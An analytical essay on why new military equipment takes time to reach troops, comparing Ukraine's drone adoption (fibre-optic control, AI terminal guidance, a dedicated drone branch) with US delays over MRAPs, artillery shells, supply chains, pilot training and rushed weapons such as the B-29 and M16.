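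Delta mainly helps commanders by cutting minutes from the time between spotting a target and firing at it, but its design also makes other software quicker to field. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) describes how Delta, Kropyva and related tools grew from separate applications into a linked system that accepts new tools quickly and keeps working when parts of it fail or lose their connection. A company with a better program for recognising vehicles in drone video can connect it to a network that units already use, instead of having to supply its own terminals and persuade every brigade to adopt them.

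Kostiuk and colleagues think the decisive advantage now comes from filtering battlefield information rather than gathering it. Thousands of drones send back far more video than anyone can watch, so AI picks out likely targets and people decide what to attack. Phachulia (2026) reports in *Innovation Under Fire* that the defence ministry has also set up an AI centre, known as A1, with British support, to connect the armed forces with technology companies. Phachulia notes that decentralised development makes experiments quick but also makes it harder to get the results to work together.

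### Fibre-optic control

Jamming is the main reason drones have changed so fast. An ordinary FPV drone receives its pilot's commands and sends back its video by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency, and the drone loses the signal if the noise is much stronger. The attacker is at a disadvantage because radio signals weaken with at least the square of the distance. A drone that is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer is 100 times closer to the jammer. If both transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's signal will be about 10,000 times stronger (100²).

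The cheapest way to counter jamming is to change frequency. In 2023 most Ukrainian FPV drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, according to Molloy, they used frequencies from 300–400 up to 1,200 megahertz, a range too wide for jammers to cover along the entire front. Many drones also switched from analogue to digital video, which can hop between frequencies. Anyone with a receiver could watch the analogue video and see where the drone was heading.

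Jammers can't interfere with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a spool of hair-thin fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the commands and video. It can also fly into buildings and cellars, where radio control fails. One soldier told Molloy that his unit often sends a fibre-optic drone to destroy the enemy's jammer first, so that ordinary FPV drones can follow.

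Ukrainians copied Russia's fibre-optic drone within a week of 7 March 2024, when Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, first documented one at the front. But a Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built a fibre-optic drone in 2022. The fibre was too expensive because spools cost $1,000 for 500 metres. A 10-kilometre flight would have used $20,000 worth of fibre, on a drone that might cost less than $1,000. Companies later bought cheaper spools from China, and domestic production grew from nothing in 2024 and 2025.

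The one-week figure is therefore the time it took people who already knew how to build something that worked. The fielding lag, counted from the 2022 prototype to mass production, was two to three years. Steckler found that Ukrainian commanders resisted fibre-optic drones at first, as they had resisted FPV drones, and it is hard to say whether this resistance or the cost delayed them more. A commander who turned down a $20,000 cable in 2022 was probably right, but refusing fibre-optic drones two years later would have been a mistake.

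Once both sides had fibre-optic drones, they improved them quickly. In January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and by the middle of the year Molloy was hearing of 40 to 50. But the heavy spool leaves less room for explosives, and the fibre catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that soldiers could shoot them down with shotguns.

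Fibre-optic drones let units avoid jamming when they had enough of the drones and the ground was open. Kostiuk and colleagues overstate this when they write that the drones made electronic warfare obsolete. Most FPV drones still used radio when Molloy's interviewees described them, and jamming also affects satellite navigation, which many larger weapons rely on.

### AI guidance for the last stretch

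AI offers another way to get past a jammer. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then takes over for the last few hundred metres, where the radio link is most likely to fail. Its software finds the target in each new camera frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture, even if the pilot's signal is lost. The drone is far from fully autonomous, because the pilot still chooses the target.

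The modules cost about $300. CSIS estimates that software for navigation and targeting has raised the success rate of cheap strike drones from about 20 per cent to as much as 70 per cent. In another estimate, CSIS says the share of drones that reach their target has risen from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The software helps against jamming and also makes up for pilots' inexperience or stress.

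A unit might pay for the module because it would need fewer drones for each success. Suppose that an ordinary drone costs $500 and reaches its target 20 per cent of the time. The unit needs five drones for each success, at a cost of $2,500. If a $300 module raises the success rate to 70 per cent, the unit needs about 1.4 drones at $800 each, or roughly $1,140. At that price, the module would break even with a success rate of only 32 per cent. It also saves pilots' time, which may be worth more to the unit than the money.

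The CSIS percentages are estimates from people close to the programme, not the results of a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. "As much as 70 per cent" is an upper limit, and fog, smoke or camouflage can make a target harder to follow. A drone that reaches a vehicle doesn't always destroy it. Still, the break-even point is so low that the modules would be worth buying even if the true gain were less than half of CSIS's estimate.

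AI guidance became important about a year after fibre-optic control. Kostiuk and colleagues date fibre-optic drones to 2024 and the wider use of machine learning to 2025. AI guidance was still spreading in late 2026. On 12 November, Militarnyi's *Greater Range and Automatic Target Tracking* (2026) reported that Vyriy had begun selling an improved Sokil drone, with automatic tracking as one of its two main selling points. Units could buy the drone through DOT-Chain the day the report appeared, but automatic tracking had taken far longer to become an ordinary feature.

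### A branch of its own

Ukraine now has the equipment, but a force also has to decide who commands it and who trains the crews. When the invasion began, the armed forces had no formal specialism for drone operators, so units that thought drones were useful formed their own teams, often with equipment from volunteers. The army has since created specialist jobs for particular types of drone, and many brigades have drone companies.

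In late 2023 Ukraine's leadership considered creating a separate branch for uncrewed systems. Most of the senior officers Honcharuk knew opposed this. They argued that each branch has its own place to fight, with the army on land, the navy at sea and the air force in the air. Because drones operate in all three, they said, the existing branches should absorb them. The supporters were mostly newcomers from civilian life. Honcharuk, who later advised the new branch's first commander, concedes that the officers were right under existing doctrine.

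A brigade commander wants drones that work closely with the brigade's own infantry and artillery, and a separate drone branch might take away the best crews. But a branch can promote people for their skill with drones, train crews to a common standard and spread one unit's discovery to the others. Rosen expected such careers to take many years to build, but Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024 and filled them partly with people who had been civilians two years earlier.

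Honcharuk reports that the branch has about 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and caused roughly a third of Russia's losses over the past year. By those figures, its members caused about 13 times as many losses per person as the military average. That average includes cooks, clerks and mechanics, as well as infantry, whose main contribution is holding the line. The branch also attracts some of the best pilots and gets much of the best equipment, and Honcharuk has an interest in its success. The figures show that a new organisation could have a large effect within about two years, but not how many of those losses the same crews would have caused if they had stayed in ordinary brigades.

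## Why was adoption slower in Iraq and Afghanistan?

The United States fought in Afghanistan for almost twenty years from 2001 and in Iraq for more than eight from 2003. Its forces had far more money than Ukraine's, and many of them were under fire, so these wars are a good test of whether fighting alone shortens the fielding lag. The results were uneven. The Marine Corps could fit new armour to its vehicles within months but took nearly three years to get a safer vehicle that already existed. An urgently requested helicopter drone took eight years.

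### The mine-resistant vehicle

About three-quarters of American casualties in the two wars came from improvised explosive devices, home-made bombs that insurgents usually hid in or beside a road. The Humvee, the standard light vehicle, had a flat bottom close to the ground that took the full force of a blast from below. A mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) is a heavy armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides. Experience in Iraq suggested that a Marine in an MRAP was four to five times less likely to be killed or hurt than one in an armoured Humvee. That figure comes from *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit of how the Marines handled requests for the vehicle.

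Rhodesia and South Africa were building mine-resistant vehicles by the 1970s. Mines had caused 70 per cent of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60 per cent in Somalia, and in 1994 an Army report on Somalia recommended mine-resistant vehicles for unsecured roads. In April 2002, eleven months before the invasion of Iraq, an Army study compared several existing models, including the Cougar, which the Marines later bought. But nobody had turned any of this into a formal requirement.

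On 17 February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq submitted an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. The Marine Corps' buying office had already seen a draft, found nine possible suppliers and planned to start fielding by March 2006. In June General Michael Hagee, the head of the Marine Corps, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured model, the M1114. In August requirements staff stopped working on the MRAP request. Hagee told the auditors he had never meant to rule out MRAPs. Nobody formally refused the request, and it stayed in a database until an IT specialist closed the entry in November 2006.

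The M1114 was a defensible choice in 2005. Most bombs then hit vehicles from the side, a factory was already making the M1114, and the first ones arrived in September. But in the summer of 2006 insurgents responded to the extra armour by planting more bombs under vehicles, where even the M1114 was weak. Commanders in western Iraq had meanwhile asked again for MRAPs, requesting 185 in May and another 1,000 in July. The Marine Corps signed a contract with one company in November and with nine in January 2007. On 2 May 2007 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made the MRAP the Pentagon's top acquisition priority.

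| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First request under review | February–August 2005 | 6 |
| No action on the request | August 2005–May 2006 | 9 |
| New request to first contract | May–November 2006 | 6 |
| First contract to first deliveries | November 2006–February 2007 | 3 |
| First deliveries to initial capability | February–October 2007 | 8 |

Twenty-one of the 32 months passed before anyone signed a contract, and for nine of those the request was going nowhere.

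The MRAP programme grew quickly once it had money and priority. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that one company built 10 vehicles in February 2007 and that the total had reached 6,935 by March 2008. By July 2009, 13,848 were in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Congress had provided about $22.7 billion. Gates's decision gave MRAP contracts a rating that obliged suppliers to fill them ahead of other orders. The Pentagon also paid to expand steel and tyre production, and some manufacturers bought steel before they had orders. The Marine Corps ordered thousands of MRAPs before realistic field tests had begun. OSRD and the atomic bomb programme had used much the same methods.

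A finished truck still needed radios, navigation equipment and jammers before it was ready for a unit. A naval centre in South Carolina installed these in 27 main configurations. According to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), work on the first ten trucks took two weeks to start and another two weeks to finish. A year later the centre completed 276 trucks in a week. Each took less than ten days, of which the installation itself took less than two days.

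Approving the first request probably would not have saved the whole 21 months. The Marine Corps told the auditors that no manufacturer had the capacity in 2005. An order for 122 Cougars that May took 13 months to complete, and four of the nine companies hired in January 2007 delivered late or failed to meet the requirements. The auditors agreed that industry was not ready, but thought it would have expanded if the Marines had placed a large order. They were probably right, since companies rarely build factories without orders. But a large order in 2005 might not have come with Gates's priority rating. The buying office's target was March 2006, 11 months before the first deliveries, which gives a rough measure of the time lost.

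Franz Gayl, a civilian Marine Corps official, accused the service of gross mismanagement in January 2008, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Inspector General to Probe Delay in Mine Resistant Vehicle Deliveries*. He alleged that the delay in delivering the vehicles had led to hundreds of casualties. The audit that followed found no criminal negligence but confirmed that the Marine Corps had not followed its own process.

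### How urgent requests worked

Commanders in the field could ask for equipment but usually could not buy it. Before a buying office could sign a contract, a headquarters in the United States had to confirm the need, choose a solution and find the money, often by taking it from another programme or a supplementary war budget. From July 2005 the Joint Staff could approve needs that several services shared, and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, a small Pentagon office, would find someone to meet them.

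Even the early steps could take a long time. In an audit of 29 Marine Corps requests, identifying and approving a solution took about six months on average, according to *Government Audit Marine Corps Rapid Acquisition System Not Effective*, an account by the Washington watchdog group POGO. By 2011, GAO had counted at least 31 separate bodies that managed urgent needs. GAO also thought the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell was too junior to make other agencies cooperate.

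Forces still received most of the equipment in approved requests much faster than the MRAP. GAO studied 23 cases and found that forces received all but one of the solutions within two years of the request's endorsement. GAO's later review, *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012), found that 26 of 30 projects had met or were expected to meet the Pentagon's two-year target, although more than half had fallen behind schedule. A major weapon takes eleven or twelve years in normal procurement, but some of the urgent projects used products already on sale, or modified versions of them, so war does not explain the whole difference.

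The two-year figure for the 23 cases also depends on when the count starts. The MRAP request of February 2005 never got through the approval process, so a count from endorsement would leave that request out. The MRAP took 17 months from the new request in May 2006, which meets the two-year test, but 32 months from the February 2005 request, which misses it by eight months.

Equipment did not always work once it was delivered. GAO's *Warfighter Support* mentions one solution that was in the field for 18 months without meeting the need. The joint process had no formal way for units to report such failures.

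The Marine Corps was fastest when new equipment fitted what it already had. It approved a first set of add-on armour in January 2004 and had installed it by April. The first M1114s arrived three months after Hagee's decision. Even MRAPs could arrive fairly quickly in small numbers. Engineers asked for 27 Cougars in December 2003 and had the first by October 2004. Approving a new kind of vehicle for general use was much harder. The working group that reviewed the 2005 request worried about cost, maintenance and whether such a heavy truck suited a force meant to travel light. These concerns were partly about organisation, which is a separate obstacle from money in Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity.

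The MQ-8C Fire Scout, the Navy's uncrewed helicopter, was delayed instead by the time it took to develop and test. After the urgent request of 2011, the Navy signed a $262 million contract in 2012 and was flying the aircraft by 2013, but development and testing lasted until 2019. The whole process took eight years, four times the Pentagon's target. GAO had warned in 2010 that trying to meet urgent needs with immature or complex technology could cause significant delays. MRAP buyers could test a few trucks from each company by blowing them up and then order the ones that protected their crews, while the Navy had to find out whether a helicopter could operate safely with nobody on board. The testing was probably not too cautious, since accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020.

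### Task Force ODIN and the lost lesson

The US Army found a good way to use drones in Iraq but failed to keep the practice. In 2006 it set up Task Force ODIN, whose armed and unarmed drones worked with Apache attack helicopters. The drones could watch an area continuously and relay radio messages to troops out of direct range. Commanders chose aircraft to suit each mission, and the unit kept upgrading its hardware and software. An Apache pilot who took part told Steckler it had felt like seeing "the future of warfare", though the brigade commander's figures for the unit's success did not come from a controlled trial.

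The Army's next serious attempt began in 2014, mainly to fill a gap left by the retirement of an old scout helicopter. The Army put Shadow drones, which infantry brigades had used for surveillance, into Apache squadrons. The infantry had liked the Shadow, but it took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that an Apache could. Apache crews were already busy and had little attention to spare for a drone that was awkward to control from the cockpit. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war.

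The Army kept the programme going until 2025. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. In 2021 the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it.

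Task Force ODIN shows that one unit can integrate a technology quickly in a limited war. But the Army's schools, promotion boards and aviation headquarters at home were responsible for spreading its methods, and little had changed there. Eight years after ODIN, the US Army still treated drones as an aid to helicopter pilots, whereas Ukraine created a separate branch for them within about two years of the full-scale invasion.

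New doctrine was also slow to arrive, although it required no factory or new technology. Steckler notes that the Army and Marine Corps did not seriously start writing new guidance on fighting insurgents for several years. Their joint manual came out in December 2006, more than five years after the war in Afghanistan began and almost four after the invasion of Iraq. The services probably spent some of that time working out what kind of war they were fighting, which Rosen considers the hardest part of innovating during wartime.

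### Limited war and total war

Haelig argues that, by Rosen's criteria, the American wars after 2001 did not clearly count as wartime for the purpose of innovation. Casualties were low by the standards of earlier wars, so few new officers with new ideas came in as replacements. The Pentagon was also still preparing for war with another great power. Of the $183.9 billion it requested for acquisition in 2017, $72.7 billion was for major programmes, most of them intended for such a war. But Haelig does not call the period peacetime either, because forces were constantly trying out equipment in combat.

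The table compares these wars with the two in which new equipment arrived fastest.

| | Britain, 1940 | Ukraine since 2022 | United States in Iraq and Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | National survival | National survival | Soldiers' lives and the outcome of a distant war |
| Contact with a capable enemy | Frequent raids by a modern air force | Constant, against an enemy with drones and jammers | Frequent bombs and ambushes, but no enemy air force |
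| Who could decide | Senior commanders and ministers close to the fighting | Front-line units for many drones, ministries for the rest | Headquarters in the United States |
| Did the product exist? | Coastal radar did, microwave airborne radar did not | Commercial drones did | MRAPs did in small numbers, the MQ-8C did not |

Three wars are too few to show which of these differences matters most, especially since several of them occurred together. Comparing 2005 with 2007 within the Iraq war is more useful because America's survival was no more at risk in the later year and the vehicle was much the same. The main change was that people with enough authority had decided to buy it and had the money to do so. A limited war therefore does not prevent a military from fielding equipment quickly, at least when the equipment is a single product that already exists.

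It is much harder to speed up every programme at once. A priority rating gets one programme its steel sooner by making other programmes wait, so it loses its value if every programme has one. Sullivan therefore doubted that other programmes could copy the MRAP's rating or its special funding. A government in a total war can partly get round this limit by taking materials and factories from civilian industry.

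The stakes also affect how soon leaders decide. A government fighting for survival would be unlikely to leave a request about its main source of casualties untouched for nine months. But such governments can be slow too. Ukraine took about a year to create a separate budget for commercial drones.

The enemy also affected how quickly the Americans improved their equipment. Insurgents in Iraq were good at changing their bombs, and the Americans repeatedly changed their armour in response. But the insurgents had no air force and could do little to jam or shoot down drones, so commanders had less reason to fix a poor drone quickly. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day against an enemy that tries to stop them. The American Switchblade drone did badly there, and Steckler attributes this to early testing that had not prepared it for the heavy jamming.

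### Why famous successes mislead

People who argue that war speeds up technology will probably cite radar, the atomic bomb and Ukraine's drones. These cases are famous because the technology arrived in time to matter, and fewer historians study projects that arrived late or never arrived.

Leaving out slow and failed projects can exaggerate how much war speeds up fielding, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 projects would each take ten years in peacetime. In a war, five take one year, ten take six years and five never reach the troops. A historian who studies only the five fastest will conclude that war makes fielding ten times faster. The average for all 15 that arrived is about 4.3 years, which is 2.3 times faster. The median for all 20, with the failures ranked as slowest, is six years, which is 1.7 times faster.

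The choice of starting date can distort the answer even more. Writers who admire the MRAP programme tend to count from Gates's decision in May 2007, which puts initial capability five months later. Its critics tend to count from the first large request in 2005, which makes the delay 32 months. The closest measure of the true fielding lag is the 66 months from the Army study of April 2002, when the product clearly existed.

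Selection can also make the system look worse than it was. The abandoned MRAP request is famous because it was a scandal, and it doesn't represent every urgent need. GAO's groups of 23 and 30 cases are a better guide because they include ordinary, little-known projects. They suggest that in a limited war, equipment can often reach troops within two years once someone in authority has endorsed the request. They are less useful for estimating how many requests were never endorsed. The February 2005 MRAP request is well documented largely because Gayl complained about it, and probably nobody audited most of the others.

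## What stays slow even in a war for survival, and what does haste cost?

Ukraine can approve a new drone in two weeks but needs about three months to train someone to fly it. A government fighting for survival can suspend its own rules at once, but it has much less control over how fast people learn, how long it takes to fit out a factory, or whether a foreign supplier will sell it magnets. Armed forces often try to save time by skipping steps, which sometimes works, but when it doesn't, fixing the resulting problems can take years.

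### Artillery shells

The 155-millimetre artillery shell is a good test of how fast factories can expand, because little else delays its supply. It is a steel body packed with explosive, and armies have used it for a century, so gunners already know how to use it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month. The US Army set monthly targets of 60,000 by October 2024, 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*. In March 2026 the United States could still make only 36,000 a month.

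That last figure comes from the Pentagon inspector general, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Oddly, it is lower than the 40,000 in Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025), published when the Army still expected to miss its target by only a few months. The two counts may cover different things. The inspector general also looked at the plants that make the metal shell bodies.

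| Plant | Monthly goal | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants were making about 10,000 more bodies than the Army could turn into finished shells, so a later step, such as filling them with explosive, may also have been a limit. The Army expected the three working plants to reach 71,000 by September 2026, Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. Under its plan, Mesquite will add 20,000, and new suppliers will add another 9,000 by December 2028. If this happens, the United States will reach its target more than three years late and nearly seven years after the invasion. It may also be short of guns by then, since Peck (2026), in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost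 in demand*, reports that the government's only barrel plant cannot keep up either.

Europe has done much better than the United States, by its officials' account. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that European capacity had grown sixfold in two years, according to Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*. The EU's defence commissioner put production at more than two million shells a year in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). That is roughly 170,000 a month, nearly five times the American figure. Both men had reason to sound confident, and the EU's formal goal was annual capacity for two million shells, which is not the same as actual output (European Commission, 2025). But even half the claimed output would put Europe well ahead. The EU spread its money across explosives, propellant and shell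 makers, while the United States relied on one new factory for nearly a third of its target.

The United States and the EU were not fighting for survival, and a government in a total war could take over civilian steelworks and would probably expand production faster. But by the end of 2022 Congress had voted billions of dollars and waived the usual rules on competitive bidding, so neither a lack of money nor paperwork explains most of the American delay.

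### Parts from China

Ukraine buys many of its drone parts from China, which is friendly with Russia. The share of its imported drone parts that came directly from China fell from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data in ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The real fall is smaller, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were probably made in China. One manufacturer, Vyriy, depended on China for nearly 90 per cent of its components three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 per cent from Ukraine.

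DroneXL (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported in March that Ukraine could build drones with no parts imported from China. Seven months later, a dozen manufacturers told the Associated Press that they still relied on China for most of their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells. Both reports can be true, because a workshop can build some drones without Chinese parts, but building millions that way would be much harder. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar share. In August Ukraine reportedly secured an exemption from EU rules so that it could keep buying Chinese components (CNA, *Europe's race to arm Ukraine*, 2026).

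Ukraine has replaced the easy imported parts first. About 85 per cent of frames are Ukrainian, but at most 25 per cent of motors and thermal cameras are, according to a survey reported by Militarnyi. A company can learn to mould frames or solder circuit boards fairly quickly. A thermal camera needs a lens made with germanium, which is abundant in China but subject to Chinese export restrictions. RUSI (2025) found that China has also begun to limit Ukraine's access to permanent magnets.

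The United States depends on many of the same suppliers. China makes about 99 per cent of the lithium-ion cells in consumer and commercial drones and 90 per cent of the neodymium magnets in their motors, according to The Next Web. The older chips that Steckler also worries about handle flight control, communications and sensors. Starting in January 2028, American law will bar the Pentagon from buying Chinese battery materials. Manufacturers need 18 to 24 months to test a new component and prove that it can replace the old one, according to an opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2026). The Pentagon could waive the ban in an emergency, but a waiver would be useless in a war with China.

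Magnets are the most cited weakness. American demand in 2025 was about 48,000 tonnes and domestic sources supplied 300, according to The Oregon Group's *US suppliers not ready for Pentagon's 2027 ban on China-sourced magnets*. Small drones need very little, however. Each motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so a drone with four motors needs 20 to 60 grams, and 300 tonnes would be enough for between 5 and 15 million drones. The government would have to take those magnets from missiles, aircraft and every other user, and much of the raw material might still pass through Chinese refineries. A wartime government might therefore supply small drones by rationing magnets, but rationing could not solve the shortage for the whole economy. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* estimates that building a complete supply chain outside China will take "years, not months".

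The Pentagon would need to know where parts come from before it could ration them. It has little insight into the vast majority of its more than 200,000 suppliers, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025).

In a war with China, the United States would probably face worse supply problems than Ukraine has. China has delayed sales to Ukraine and made them more expensive, but it has not stopped them. It would be unlikely to sell as freely to a country it was fighting.

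### Training pilots

Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective. War has allowed Ukraine to train far more people at once, with over 30 drone schools and more than 50,000 new pilots in 2025, but each student still needs those three months. The Strategist estimates that a new battlefield technology stays useful for four to six weeks, so the equipment may change two or three times before a student finishes.

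The US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps' courses take between two and fifteen days. Operators of larger American drones train for at least a year. Ukraine's experience suggests that graduates of the short courses would still have a lot to learn in combat.

Crewed aircraft take longer still. The F-16 fighter first flew in 1974, so it needed no inventing or testing when the United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should have it. Experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, fifteen months after the decision. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and in that time it had crashes linked to pilot error. Some of the wait was political, because allied governments had to agree on who would give up aircraft and when. But pilots also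 had to change habits built up over years in Soviet-designed jets, and mechanics had to learn a different aircraft.

### Why most drones still need a pilot

Training matters largely because drones can't fly and fight by themselves. In August 2026 Steckler found that all the uncrewed systems used in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot, and many needed a crew. Even a drone with AI guidance needs a pilot to choose the target.

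Software on a drone can recognise familiar types of vehicle reasonably well, but it has more trouble telling a working tank from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian. Navigation is also hard when the enemy jams satellite signals. A drone can compare its camera's view with stored satellite images, but this works best from high up, and FPV drones fly low. The enemy also tries to fool the software with plywood decoys, smoke and cloaks that hide body heat. US Marines once evaded an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

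Steckler compares this with Waymo, whose driverless taxis have room for bulky sensors and large batteries. Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and the cars still sometimes need advice from remote staff. No drone company has comparable data for a front line that changes every week. War produces such data, which is one reason to expect Ukraine to make progress here before countries at peace do.

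Drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, are also immature. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated". The claim is more credible because the company would profit from the hype. A month later Kostiuk and colleagues found that small teams of people and machines were more practical than swarms because communications and reliability were limited. Keeping a pilot is also partly a choice, so that human operators retain control over decisions to kill.

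This delay may shrink faster than any other that persists in wartime. AI is advancing very quickly, and civilian companies make most of that progress whether or not there is a war. The difficulty is fitting it into a small, cheap drone, which cannot use a data centre when its radio link is jammed. Larger aircraft have more room for computers and power, and Steckler expects capable autonomy soon for the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany fighters. His judgement about small drones could be out of date within a year.

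### How many wartime aircraft were pre-war designs?

People who doubt that war speeds up new weapons often argue that, before Pearl Harbor, American engineers had already designed nearly every combat aircraft that mattered in the war. This is broadly true if "designed" means that the government had ordered a prototype. The B-17 and B-24 bombers and the Lightning, Corsair, Mustang and Thunderbolt fighters had all flown by December 1941. The Hellcat, the Navy's most successful fighter, first flew in June 1942 and the B-29 heavy bomber that September, but the armed forces had ordered both before the attack. Lockheed did not begin work on the P-80 jet fighter until 1943, and although it flew in January 1944, it never fought in the war.

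The dates also show why later designs had so little chance of seeing combat. The B-29 flew its first combat mission in June 1944, about 45 months after the prototypes were ordered in September 1940. A bomber started on the day of Pearl Harbor and developed at the same pace would have been ready in September 1945, just after Japan's surrender. Fighters were quicker to develop. The Hellcat took 26 months from order to combat, so a similar fighter started in December 1941 could have fought from early 1944, but the Navy did not need one because it already had the Hellcat.

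However, some aircraft ordered before Pearl Harbor were already products of war or rearmament. The Mustang began as a British order in the spring of 1940, when Britain was at war, and the United States ordered the Hellcat and B-29 while it was rearming. Wartime changes also made some of these designs much better. The early Mustang performed poorly at high altitude until engineers fitted it with the British Merlin engine in 1942, and it then escorted bombers deep into Germany. Air forces had time to improve existing aircraft during the war, but usually not to develop new ones from scratch.

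### What haste has cost

The Mesquite shell factory shows what can happen when a government takes a shortcut to avoid a production delay. In late 2022 General Dynamics, the main American maker of shell bodies, offered the Army a production line from the Turkish company Repkon. General Dynamics could have copied its existing plant at Scranton, but Repkon's equipment was available immediately. The news organisation ProPublica reconstructed what followed by interviewing 36 people who work or used to work for the company, the military or the White House. General Dynamics disputes ProPublica's account.

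Repkon had built the line for an older shell made of a different steel. The Army never saw a complete line in operation and did not require proof that this one could make the newer shell. It considered no rival bids. It then ordered three of the lines, although General Dynamics had proposed only one. The atomic bomb programme had also paid for several routes before it knew which would work, but those routes differed from one another. The Army's three lines share one untried design, so a basic flaw in it will probably stop all of them.

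At General Dynamics' plant in Mesquite, robot arms caught fire, workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going, and the company missed eight deadlines. The Army has paid $533 million and has not received a usable shell. General Dynamics is now replacing most of the equipment with traditional machines like those at Scranton, and expects to start production in 2027, five years after the first contract. Copying the Scranton plant would very likely have been faster, although it would have seemed slower in 2022.

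The B-29 is harder to judge, because haste killed many airmen but also got the bomber into combat before the war ended. The Army ordered hundreds before the first one had flown, so factories were preparing to build it while engineers were still discovering its faults. The worst was an engine that overheated and caught fire. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype, killing everyone on board. A year later, finished bombers needed so many changes that mechanics and factory workers spent weeks modifying them in the open at airfields in Kansas. The engine was still giving trouble when the war ended, two and a half years after the crash. Steckler writes that the B-29 force lost more aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. Other accounts make the probably safer claim that it lost more to accidents and mechanical failures of all kinds than to enemy fire. But if the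 Army had finished testing before it tooled up the factories, the bomber might well have missed the war.

The M16 rifle brought no such benefit. An early version did well in trials in Vietnam in 1962. The Army then changed the gunpowder because the manufacturer could not mass-produce the original to specification. It issued the rifle widely without properly testing it with the new powder, which made it fire faster and left more dirt inside. The chamber, where the cartridge sits, had no chrome lining to resist corrosion, and many soldiers received no cleaning kit. By 1967 rifles were jamming in battle, and some Marines died beside weapons they had been trying to clear. A congressional inquiry that year condemned the Army's handling of the problem. Chrome-lined chambers, a redesigned buffer, cleaning kits and better instruction had largely fixed the rifle by about 1968, about three years after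 American troops began to receive it in large numbers.

The Army's failure with body armour was incomplete testing. It bought about five million protective plates during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2009 it withdrew some 16,000 sets after an audit, and in 2011 the Pentagon's inspector general found that it had not carried out all the required ballistic tests. The auditors did not show that the plates were generally defective. Steckler calls the armour "untested", but "inadequately tested" is more accurate. The Army probably saved some weeks on each batch, but for years could not assure soldiers that their armour met the standard.

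### When the new weapon replaces an old one

In these cases, the danger came from faulty equipment, but the political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that innovation can make a force less effective even when the new equipment works. The risk is greatest when a force's commitments are growing but its resources are not. To close the gap, its leaders bet on a new capability before they have good reason to trust it, and they run down older capabilities to free resources for it. War then exposes what the new capability cannot do alone.

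Kuo's main example is the British Army, which put great faith in tanks between the world wars and neglected methods for using them with infantry and artillery. In North Africa, British armoured units repeatedly attacked with too little support and lost heavily to German anti-tank guns.

This pressure came from tight peacetime budgets, so it does not directly show what wartime haste does. A total war brings in money and people, which should reduce the need to give up old capabilities, although it also adds commitments. Kuo's warning applies best to a force that rushes to transform itself before a war. For example, an army that gave up artillery to pay for drones would have struggled in the fog around Pokrovsk in 2025, when ordinary drone cameras could see very little.

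### Where disposable systems stop helping

The best reply to these warnings is that soldiers can test cheap systems in combat and drop the ones that fail, as Ukrainian units do. The United States has also had some success with this approach. In the summer of 2025, a small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in combat against Iran. Steckler accepts that field trials by users may be enough for cheap equipment with a narrow job.

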